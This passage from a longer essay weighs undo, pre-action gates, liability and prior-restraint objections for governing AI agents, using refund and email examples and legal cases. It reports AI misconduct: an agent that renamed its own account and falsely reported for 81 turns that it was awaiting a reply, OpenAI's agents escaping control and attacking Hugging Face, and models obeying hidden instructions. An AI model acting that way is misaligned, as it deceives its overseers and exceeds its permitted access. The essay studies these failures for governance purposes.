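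An agent can pay twice even without any restoration if the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) simulated lost confirmations. Their agents completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could do, they recovered correctly from a lost confirmation only 47% of the time. Agents that just tried again duplicated an outside effect, such as a charge, in 53% of trials.

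The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Where the service supported such keys, the agents caused no duplicates. In five of the 12 tasks the service had no protection against repeats, and every retry caused a duplicate, with or without a key. The shop can therefore retry a payment safely only if its payment company guards against repeats.

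The main experiment used two small models, but newer ones make similar mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite another test in which leading models duplicated a request in 56% to 74% of episodes. They also compare the recovery systems of 2026, including the ones above, and find that a company using any of them still has to deal with whatever has already reached an outside service. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability in such systems, and even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments. Few systems record which information led to which actions, so someone who discovers that a customer record was false usually can't find everything the agent did because of it.

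### Which failures undo would have reached

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents working on research questions and programming tasks. The language model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, whether anything contradicted it and which safeguards could have caught it.

Errors began early, typically about a fifth of the way through a run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next step but kept the mistaken belief that had led to the error.

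| Safeguard | Share of the 95 failures it could have caught |
| --- | --- |
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, agreed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping an agent that is stuck | 40% |
| Human review | 33% |

Returning the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. Undoing an error also requires someone to notice it, which is probably why the study credits saved checkpoints with catching only one failure.

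These figures are judgements about what would have helped, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place. No person checked Claude's records against a second reading. None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so the study can't show how well anyone recovers from a payment or an email. The paper's only example of that kind of problem comes from another test set. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

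### How far undo moves the point of commitment

When a company can restore the earlier state exactly, an action that has already run is, for practical purposes, not yet final. Suppose an AI agent overwrites a shop's refund rules. The shop can undo this as long as it has the old copy and permission to restore it, and nobody has relied on the new version. The mistake becomes final when one of those conditions fails, for example when the shop deletes its backups after 30 days or the agent starts paying refunds under the new rules. The shop can delay this by keeping backups longer, or by having the agent use the old rules until someone has read the new ones. If the edit can still be undone the next morning, a manager who checks the file then can stop the mistake as well as one who reviewed the edit in advance, and can do so at a time that suits her.

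Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure, because someone else already has the information. It can't undo a physical injury either. Anthropic's sample of agents' riskiest requests includes moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, where an accident could burn someone, although Anthropic can't tell whether any of the requests were real.

Irreversible effects are harder to recognise when other people have acted on the decision, because the company's records may look fully repaired. A lender whose agent wrongly refuses a loan can approve it a week later and correct the file, but by then the applicant may have lost the house to another buyer.

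## Prevention compared with liability

The applicant who lost the house can sue the lender. Damages will not bring the house back, but a lender that expects to pay them has a reason to correct its agent before the agent refuses anyone else. Judging decisions afterwards can therefore prevent irreparable harm, as long as somebody who could prevent it expects to pay damages. Long before AI agents existed, economists compared liability with rules set in advance, mostly for cars, factories and power plants. Their reasoning is a good test of the claim that stepping in before an action gives more protection.

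### The argument premise by premise

The case for stepping in first has four premises.

1. Only a check made before an action can stop that action.
2. Nobody can repair some harms, so stopping them is the only protection.
3. An agent has no money to lose, so the threat of a penalty does not make it careful.
4. A gate also produces a record, so a company that checks first can still do everything that a company with only a log can do.

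Kaptein and colleagues argue that checking actions beforehand and reading the log afterwards are "strictly ordered by governance strength", and that only checking beforehand can satisfy a regulation that demands prevention.

Only an earlier check can stop an action, but that alone is not a reason to check every action. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene. It can prevent an act, as a fence around a reservoir does. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when a city fines a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and make someone pay. In Shavell's example, the state could prevent bad driving by putting a police officer in every car, but this would be far too expensive, so it penalises bad driving and the accidents it causes. Most dangerous behaviour does no harm, and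 Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all of it instead of only the cases that cause harm.

A gate is like an officer in every car, but much cheaper, since ordinary code can check a refund in milliseconds. Shavell's objection is therefore weaker for agents than for drivers. The remaining drawback is that the gate stops some proper actions by mistake.

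The fact that a harm is irreparable does not by itself justify controlling decisions in advance. A pedestrian's death is as irreparable as a leaked address, yet the law leaves most driving decisions to the driver and relies on penalties and damages to encourage care. Whether harm can be repaired matters a great deal to the victim, but the choice between advance control and liability depends at least as much on whether the person who could prevent the harm has a strong enough reason to do so.

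An agent itself has no such reason, because it cannot pay damages. The law already deals with wrongdoers who cannot pay. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, lists several remedies, including vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the wrongdoer pay instead. For the shop's agent, that party could be the shop or the developer of the model. (The prospect of review can influence agents too, but it was part of what led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.)

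The premise about records comes closest to justifying the word "strictly". A company with a gate can set it to let everything through, so it has every option open to a company that only keeps a log. If gates were free and never made mistakes, adding one could not make a company worse off. But Kaptein and colleagues' formula allows for costs. Under the formula, a company should maximise the value of the tasks its agents complete while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget, B. The basic form counts a $40 overpayment and a leaked address as one violation each. Kaptein and colleagues say that a cost for each kind of violation is easy to add, and once a company adds these costs, the better method depends on the numbers.

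### A model of the costs

Suppose that the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. These figures and those that follow are invented.

A gate catches 95% of the harmful actions, so on average half of one gets through. It also wrongly stops 7% of the other 9,990, or about 699, and each of these costs $2 in staff time and delay. The alternative is a review at the end of the month, which finds 80% of the harmful actions and recovers 90% of the money lost in those it finds. The review therefore recovers 72% of the total loss and leaves 28%. If each harmful action loses L dollars, the costs are:

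Review: 10 × 0.28 × L = 2.8L

Gate: 10 × 0.05 × L + 699.3 × 2 = 0.5L + 1,399

When nothing can be recovered, as with a leak, the review leaves the whole loss of 10L.

| Harmful action | Cost with later review | Cost with a gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A $200 refund paid in error | $560 | About $1,500 |
| A $100,000 leak with no recovery | $1,000,000 | About $51,400 |

The gate costs nearly three times as much as the review for the refunds, and about a twentieth as much for the leaks. For recoverable losses, the two methods cost the same when 2.8L = 0.5L + 1,399, which gives L ≈ $608. Below that, the shop saves money by paying the refunds and checking them later.

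The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Loss per harmful action at which the gate becomes cheaper |
| --- | --- |
| As above | $608 |
| 1 harmful action in 10,000 | $6,086 |
| 100 harmful actions in 10,000 | $60 |
| Each false alarm costs $20 | $6,081 |
| Review finds only 40% of harmful actions | $237 |
| No loss can be recovered | $147 |
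| The gate misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.4% of the rest | $73 |

A safer agent makes the gate harder to justify, because the gate raises nearly as many false alarms but has less harm to prevent. The last row uses the error rates that Anthropic reported for its classifier. The classifier misses more than three times as many harmful actions as the invented gate, but it rarely stops a proper refund. That makes it the better choice for $200 refunds, at about $420 compared with $560 for the review.

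The review also costs money. If an employee who earns $30 an hour spends 30 seconds on each action, the review costs $2,500, and the total for the $200 refunds rises to $3,060, about twice the cost of the gate. If a program does the comparison for a cent an action, the total is $660 and the review is again cheaper. If reviewing costs at least 14 cents more per action than running the gate, the gate is cheaper no matter how small the losses are.

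The model treats the ten mistakes as unrelated, but agents often repeat the same mistake. If a single fault causes all ten bad refunds, a nightly review may catch it after two or three and prevent the rest, unless the agent pays all ten within a minute.

The model also counts every loss as if the shop bore it. The shop does bear the overpaid refunds, but the leaks harm its customers. Suppose customers trace only one leak in a thousand to the shop, which then pays the full $100,000. A leak then costs the shop $100 on average, so ten leaks cost it $1,000. The gate would cost it about $1,450, including what it pays for the leaks that still get through. A shop that considers only its own money saves about $450 by going without the gate, while its customers suffer $950,000 in leaks that the gate would have stopped.

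### Shavell's four factors

The law can deal with that shop by making it pay for leaks or by requiring the gate. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to administer.

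The chance of escaping suit undermines liability for the leaks. The standard remedy is to raise damages. If an injurer pays for only a fraction q of the harms it causes, damages of h/q for a harm of h restore the full incentive. If victims trace one leak in ten, the shop would owe ten times the harm. If they trace one in a thousand, it would owe $100 million for a single $100,000 leak, which no kitchen shop could pay.

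Liability deters people less when they can't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. If they pay only when harm occurs, liability deters them only if they have at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. A certain fine for the act itself deters them if they have just 50. For the same reason, a modest fine for sending customer emails without checking the address could influence a shop even if damages for a leak would bankrupt it.

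Agents make this problem worse. A careless employee can send only a limited number of emails in a day, but a faulty agent can repeat its mistake with every customer before anyone checks its work, so a small company can cause far more harm than its assets could cover.

Differences in knowledge often favour liability. The shop knows what kettles cost and whether a refund is generous or foolish, and a regulator does not. If the shop has to bear the consequences, it will use what it knows. Harm is also evidence of danger. Shavell writes that when the state can't tell how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed, it makes more sense to penalise someone for a resulting injury than for leaving the wire exposed.

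When the state knows more than the company, the argument favors prevention over liability. In Shavell's example, the state knows that an insecticide is carcinogenic and its users do not. Similarly, a regulator that receives incident reports from many companies may learn before an individual shop does that a model obeys instructions hidden in customers' messages. The regulator could require a safeguard or just warn the shops, which Shavell notes may be enough when the information is easy to communicate.

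A liability system needs administering only when harm occurs, whereas inspectors also have to visit careful companies. But each liability case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Few people would sue over a $40 refund that an agent wrongly refused, so liability gives a shop little reason to correct an agent that causes many customers small losses.

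Because the agent can't pay damages, a court also has to decide which company will. The shop sets the refund limit and decides which records the agent can read. The developer trains the model and knows how it behaved in tests. If a court makes only the shop pay for a fault in the model, the shop can change supplier or demand better terms, but it can't retrain the model. Making each company pay for faults in what it controls gives both a reason to prevent them, though the companies can then argue in court over who controlled what.

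The form of liability also affects how much a company uses its agents. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for whatever harm it causes. Suppose all 10,000 actions in the model are emails, and a court considers the gate sufficient care. On average, half a leak still gets through, which costs customers $50,000, or $5 an email. Under negligence the shop pays none of this, so it will let the agent send emails that are worth only $1 to the business. Under strict liability it pays the $5, so it may use the agent less. Safety rules have the same weakness as negligence if they require a gate but do not limit how much work a company gives its agents.

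### Rules and liability together

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the comparison into mathematical form. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident with harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability, a company with assets y that pays for a fraction q of its accidents minimises

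x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Under liability, a company takes too little care if it might not be sued for the harm it causes or if its assets are smaller than the harm. A regulator can order any level of care but can't observe how much harm each company could cause, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average risk.

For example, suppose that p(x) = 1/(1 + x) and that two companies have ample assets. The first company's agent could cause a harm of $2,500, and the second's could cause a harm of $10,000. The best level of care is then √h − 1, which is $49 for the first company and $99 for the second. Suppose also that 64% of harms lead to payment.

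| Method | Care by the low-risk company | Care by the high-risk company | Average cost of care and expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | $49 | $99 | $149.00 |
| Liability alone | $39 | $79 | $152.75 |
| One rule for both | $78 | $78 | $157.11 |
| Liability and a rule requiring $49 | $49 | $79 | $151.50 |

Combining the rule with liability does best. The rule can be low because it has to correct only the low-risk company, while the threat of damages leads the high-risk company to do more than the rule requires. If only 4% of harms led to payment, liability alone would cost an average of $389. The best policy would then be the rule of $78, and adding liability would change nothing. If every harm led to full payment, liability alone would be ideal and the rule would be unnecessary.

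Shavell proves in general that liability alone is best when it gives a full incentive, regulation alone is best when that incentive is very weak, and using both is best in between. So no method is always the best way for the law to control risk. For agents, the model supports requiring a minimum of prevention and adding liability on top, at least for harms that victims sometimes trace and companies can partly pay for.

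### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital was already subject to Rule 15c3-5. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had adopted the rule in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them.

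According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new software in late July 2012 on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician left out one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old function on. On August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders. The old function kept sending smaller orders to fill them because it did not detect when they were full. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

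No AI was involved, but the failures were like those in agent systems. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the server did not receive that record. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's main risk monitor showed trades only after they had happened, sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

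Knight checked its orders too early, before they reached the faulty server, and the SEC faulted it for lacking adequate controls at the last point before the market. Comparing the orders entering the server with those leaving it would have shown 212 going in and a rapidly growing number coming out. The shop's refund check would fail in the same way if a fault between the check and the payment company sent each approved refund a thousand times.

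Rule 15c3-5 requires prevention, but the SEC enforces it by punishing brokers afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the loss. It could have fined Knight for that even without a loss, but acted only after the loss occurred. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

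In Knight's case, neither the threat of loss nor regulation was enough. Knight's loss was 38 times as large as its penalty, so it had a strong financial reason to build the missing check. But a threat of loss works only on a company that is aware of the risk. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell shows that the case for regulation is stronger when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. The rule did not prevent Knight's loss either, because someone also had to find out whether the controls it required were in place and working.

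### Rules, liability or insurance for AI

Researchers who study AI regulation disagree over similar questions. Kaptein and colleagues favour checks in advance and present their system as a way to meet the duties in the EU's AI Act. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009), Schwartzstein and Shleifer make an economic argument for advance rules in general, based on how they affect the companies that must follow them. Courts make errors, and a company that can't predict whether it will lose a lawsuit may not start a useful business. A safety standard set beforehand reduces that uncertainty if complying lowers the penalties or, in some situations, removes liability.

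A clear list of required checks would be a relief to a shop that wants to use an agent, but removing liability altogether would also remove the incentive to do more than the rules require. In the example of the two companies, the high-risk company spent $79 on care because it feared damages. If complying with the $49 rule protected it from being sued, it would spend only $49.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues for liability as the main tool. It objects to the reliance on human oversight in a draft of the AI Act, because people can't judge every output of a large system, samples often miss rare failures, and people who do notice a failure may react too slowly to stop its effects. Under liability, by contrast, companies understand that if their system breaks the law, they must know what data went into it and how to retrain it.

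Their criticism of human oversight has held up well, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. It applies less to a software gate, which can check every refund and is never too slow. Liability has its own weakness here, since somebody has to notice the harm before anyone can sue.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what should happen to the people AI harms anyway. Some dangers appear only when people use a system, so advance rules will not anticipate them all. The EU adopted the AI Act, which imposes duties in advance, and revised its law on defective products. It never adopted the proposed AI Liability Directive, which acknowledged that people harmed by AI have difficulty proving their case.

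Tran is mainly concerned with harm that crosses borders. A company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model, and a patient who receives dangerous advice may be able to sue the local company but not the American one. Tran looks for solutions in the arrangements for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, such as strict liability and shared funds that pay victims. Tran proposes no particular institution because governments competing over AI are unlikely to agree on one.

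Private insurance is already available on a small scale, and according to Tran, major insurers are testing policies that cover losses from chatbots' false statements. Shavell points out that insurance compensates victims much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the case for liability has to rest largely on the care that liability encourages. Insurance can preserve that incentive if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, full cover weakens the incentive. Agents may be easier to insure than drivers, because an insurer can check a good log to see whether the gate was switched on, but has to guess how attentive a driver is.

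The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued for a broader kind of protection, in which society builds up its ability to withstand and recover from the disruption that AI causes. They compare AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. The comparison is fair for many harms, but traffic law also lets the police take a dangerous car off the road before it causes an accident.

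### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it has produced since, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

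In its suit, California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and that this testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. No court has ruled on the suit.

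The penalties alone would be too small to be a deterrent. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It might instead count each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a violation by each defendant, but the total would still be only $3.5 million. Surrendering profits could cost the defendants much more, though the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing.

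The court orders California is seeking therefore matter most. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that they would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. California is using a lawsuit about past harm to try to prevent future harm. Shavell's account of injunctions fits the case fairly well. He thinks they suit cases where the threat of damages is not enough, and continuing dangers that courts can recognise with some confidence, often because the activity has already caused harm.

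Florida's suit against OpenAI in June, over ChatGPT's effects on the public, relies more on traditional liability. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026), and the state seeks court orders and up to $10,000 per violation.

If California wins, a judge will have to decide what counts as a secure test, and OpenAI knows far more about that than any court. OpenAI's fix in early July lasted only about a day once testing resumed, and an order that lists specific safeguards could become outdated just as quickly. An order that requires OpenAI to show regularly that its test environments are secure, and to let outsiders check, would depend less on what the judge knows in advance.

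## Objections to making wrongs impossible

If California wins, a court may order OpenAI to change how it tests its models before anyone else is harmed. The same court would almost certainly refuse to stop a newspaper from printing a libellous article, even though the newspaper might later have to pay damages. American law treats stopping speech in advance as worse than punishing it afterwards. Some of the reasons apply to any system that checks everything first, including a gate on an AI agent. The gate protects people from the agent's mistakes, but it also gives whoever writes its rules power over those people.

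### Prior restraint

Lawyers call an official restriction on speech before publication a prior restraint. The best-known example is the English Licensing Act of 1662, under which nobody could print anything without a licence and only twenty master printers could work. The Yale law professor Emerson recounted in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) that the House of Commons let the system lapse in 1695 because of its absurdities and petty grievances, without discussing whether free printing was good. The jurist William Blackstone later supplied the principle, writing that the liberty of the press consists in laying "no previous restraints upon publications" and that anyone who publishes something illegal must take the consequences.

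The leading American case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let the state sue to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. The Saturday Press, a Minneapolis weekly, had alleged that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and that law officers were doing little about it. After nine issues, a state court banned its publishers from ever producing such a newspaper again. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four.

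The dissenters pointed out that the publishers didn't need anyone's approval to print and risked punishment only if they offended again. Although the punishment would have come after publication, Emerson explains why it would have worked as censorship. A single judge could jail the publishers for up to a year, without a jury, for breaking a vague order, so to be safe they would have had to show the judge anything doubtful before printing it.

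According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, courts now apply a "heavy presumption" that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. The presumption has exceptions. Even in *Near*, the chief justice accepted that a government at war could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

Emerson gives several reasons for treating licensing differently from prosecution after publication. A licenser examines everything, whereas a prosecutor looks mainly at what people complain about. A licenser's career also depends on finding things to censor. An article may go out of date while it waits for approval, and the licenser can refuse it "by a simple stroke of the pen", but a prosecutor has to spend time and money proving a case to a jury. Licensing also happens largely out of sight, so the public can't criticise the decisions or judge what it has missed.

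Some publishers prefer licensing because with a licence they know in advance that they won't be punished. Emerson accepts that this suits them but thinks society loses, since bolder writers would have risked punishment to publish. He also concedes that harsh punishment, ruthlessly enforced, can suppress more speech than licensing.

### Rules that people cannot break

A related objection applies beyond speech. *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (Cheng, 2006) distinguishes "fiat", in which the state forbids something and punishes offenders, from "structure", in which it makes the offence difficult to commit. If post boxes were open wicker baskets, the police could never catch everyone who stole a letter. Steel boxes prevent nearly all the thefts, so the police have only a few determined thieves to deal with. Similarly, because employers withhold tax from wages, Americans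 report their wages much more reliably than income that the tax authority has no similar way of checking.

*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) uses the term "technological management" for measures that limit what people can do in practice instead of telling them what they ought to do. One example is a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) compares this kind of control with a speed bump. A driver can still take the bump too fast and damage the car, but a device that controls the speed for her leaves her no decision to make.

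Cheng favours structure and thinks legislatures neglect it. He takes seriously the objection that people may not notice a restriction built into their surroundings and so will not protest against it. He answers that governments should be open about such measures. He has no design that would meet the objection that people should be free to break the law and accept the punishment. He acknowledges that a society that relied more on structure would have to put less weight on individual choice.

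People value being able to choose whether to comply, sometimes even when removing that choice would save lives. Brownsword recalls an American proposal for cars that would not move until the occupants had fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that this would save 7,000 lives a year, but the proposal failed in the 1970s amid complaints about "big brotherism".

Breaking a rule can also reveal that the rule is bad. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. *The Value of Breaking the Law*, a post by Schneier, gives a stronger example. Minnesota had laws against sodomy until 2001 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. If the police had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s, few people in Minnesota could have lived openly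 in the same-sex relationships that changed public opinion.

Custers compares law-breaking to variation in evolution, which a species needs to adapt. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because most mutations do no good and neither does most law-breaking, such as burglary. But he argues that people can't tell in advance which rules will turn out to be unjust.

### A refund, a hidden rule and a message

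Suppose the shop's gate blocks any refund more than 30 days after delivery. A customer's kettle fails on day 35, and the law where she lives entitles her to her money back. The agent proposes a $40 refund, the gate blocks it, and the agent apologises and closes the conversation. The shop's records count the blocked refund as a violation prevented and don't include her complaint. A refund paid by mistake would have appeared on the shop's bank statement, but a wrongly withheld one doesn't, so the shop seems to have saved money.

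Or suppose that the shop bought its gate from a software vendor, whose standard settings block refunds to anyone who has already had two that year. When a customer with a third faulty item asks why she can't have her money back, the staff can't tell her, because the shop has never looked at the settings. Custers describes the same difficulty with rules built into technology generally, where people who want to contest a rule may not know who made it. He also notes that a customer could cross out an unfair clause in a paper contract and sign the rest, but can't do this on a website with a box to tick.

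The third case is closest to *Near*. A tenant asks her AI assistant to email her neighbours and tell them that their landlord has bribed a building inspector. The company that provides the assistant has a rule against defamation, and its gate blocks the email because the email accuses a named person of a crime. The accusation may be true, in which case the neighbours needed to hear it. If it is false, the landlord could have sued her after she sent the email.

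### Whose freedom a gate restricts

One reply is that an AI agent has no freedom to lose. Brownsword cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose laws steer citizens so smoothly that they almost always act well but can't explain why. She worries that such people would no longer be moral beings. There is no need to worry about the moral development of an AI agent that handles refunds. Such an agent also can't take the consequences of its actions, as Blackstone expected writers to do.

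Another reply is that the First Amendment limits the government rather than private businesses such as the shop. A shop that caps its agent's refunds is doing much the same as giving instructions to a new employee. Also, nobody has a right to an extra $360 or to a stranger's home address. These replies are enough to answer the objection for the shop's two original mistakes.

Objections based on the agent's freedom don't help the customer whose kettle failed on day 35. She has a legal right to a refund, and the shop refused it without anyone considering her case. The shop owes her the same whether software or an employee refused her.

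They also don't help the tenant, because the message is hers and the agent only delivers it. But a gate could protect her from the agent's mistakes without judging what she wants to say. It could show her the text and recipients and require her to confirm before sending, so she could catch a wrong address or an accusation the agent had made up. Once she confirmed, the message would go out and she would answer for it, as Blackstone proposed. If the gate still blocked the message, it would be restricting her, not the agent. That can be justified for something like the troopships, where publication could lead to deaths and no later penalty would help. It is much harder to justify for an accusation of bribery, which the landlord can deny and take to court.

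A simple gate treats everyone alike, which prevents favouritism but also ignores good reasons for an exception. Cheng points out that when nearly everyone breaks a law, the police choose whom to punish, which invites discrimination. Likewise, an employee might waive the 30-day limit for a customer she likes and apply it to one she doesn't. A simple gate would treat both alike, but it would also treat a customer who was in hospital on day 30 like one who forgot. Custers gives the example of a driver caught by a speed camera while taking his wife, who is in labour, to hospital. A court can consider his reasons and cancel the fine, but the camera can't.

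### Appeals and reviews of refusals

Brownsword proposes conditions that would make technological management legitimate, including public debate about its terms, clear limits on its use, someone who answers for it when it goes wrong, and possibly an appeal to a human. Such safeguards can have a large effect. American states and cities used to censor films before release, but the courts imposed strict procedural requirements that helped to almost end the practice, according to Schmidt's *Prior Restraint and Censorship*.

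Most of what Emerson disliked about licensing has a counterpart at the shop's gate, and the shop can do something about each.

| Weakness of licensing | At the shop's gate | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The licenser examines everything | The gate checks every action | Block only where a mistake would be serious |
| Delay | A refund waits all weekend for a manager | Set a deadline for the decision |
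| Refusing is easy | The shop saves $40 by refusing | Review refusals as well as payments |
| No hearing | The agent closes the conversation | Let the customer appeal to an employee who can pay |
| Secrecy | The customer never learns of the rule | Name the rule in the refusal and publish it |
| The censor needs things to censor | The vendor advertises how many violations it blocks | Judge the vendor on wrongful refusals too |

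An appeal helps only people who make one. In the invented example used earlier to compare costs, the gate wrongly stopped about 699 proper actions and rightly stopped between nine and ten harmful ones. If each wrongful refusal affects a different customer and one in twenty of those customers appeals, about 35 will appeal and the other 664 will get no remedy. But if someone at the shop reviews 100 randomly chosen refusals, about 99 will be mistakes, and the shop will know that the rule is at fault and not just a few decisions. It can then correct the rule and contact everyone it turned away.

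A gate can record each attempt it stops, which answers part of the argument about breaking rules. If the log contains 200 blocked refunds for kettles that failed between day 31 and day 60, the shop has evidence that its limit is too short, even though it never paid any of them. But once the shop tells its agent about the 30-day rule, the agent will usually stop proposing late refunds, and the gate will have nothing to record. The shop then has to count the customers who asked for late refunds instead.

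The shop also can't tell from the log whether a longer limit would attract false claims. It could find out by paying one in twenty late refunds, chosen at random, and asking for the kettles back. With 200 late claims, this would cost $400. Testing a rule against leaks in the same way would be indefensible, because the shop would be exposing real customers' data to find out whether leaks mattered.

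Brownsword also suggests that a technical restriction should stop no more than the equivalent written rule would forbid, which is a harder condition to meet. Schneider showed that a gate that monitors only the agent's steps must be stricter than the rule to stop every leak. The company therefore has to choose between letting some leaks through and blocking some messages that break no rule. The people whose messages it blocks should at least be able to find out that it made this choice.

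### One gate for many users

A customer who thinks the shop's refund rule is unfair can buy her next kettle somewhere else. She would face the same rule there, though, if thousands of shops used the same vendor's gate with the same standard settings. The tenant can still open her email and type the message herself, so the block on her assistant is much milder than the Licensing Act. But if the company that provides her assistant also runs her email and applies the rule there, she needs another provider, and she may not find one if the few large providers all adopt similar rules.

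Concentration also makes it easier for governments to suppress messages. Cheng says a chief advantage of structural laws is that they apply to a few large institutions, which are easy to find and have strong reasons to comply. That is why withholding tax through employers works so well, and censorship could work equally well for the same reason. England's limit of twenty master printers gave the authorities few people to watch, and a modern government would have even fewer to watch if a handful of companies controlled what most agents can send. Cheng doubts that structure would tempt governments to regulate too much, because designing it costs money, but with agents, companies will already have paid for the gate. Where a language model applies rules written in ordinary English, as Google's does, banning a new topic may take only one more sentence.

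If a government ordered a provider to block messages on a subject, an American court would probably treat the order as a prior restraint, but the First Amendment doesn't apply when the provider decides to block them itself. Schmidt similarly attributes the decline of film censorship partly to the industry's voluntary rating system, which replaced official judgements with private ones. Custers objects that technology companies already decide what counts as hate speech or fake news without parliamentary debate. Brownsword would hold private preventive measures to the same general principles as public ones, and would have courts review any measure that someone challenges.

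If attackers find a way to hide instructions in customers' messages, a provider with a shared gate can protect every shop at once, while thousands of shops working separately would take much longer. It makes sense to limit the gate to stopping attacks and data leaks, which almost nobody affected would want to let through. Providers can leave refund policies and accusations against landlords to the shops and users concerned, because reasonable people disagree about them and may need to change the rules later.

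An appeal is also less useful against a large provider than against a shop. The tenant would be asking the company to judge its own rule, and if it rejected her appeal, she would have nobody else to ask. An outside body could help her only if it could see the rule, find out how many messages the gate had blocked under it, and order the company to change the rule.
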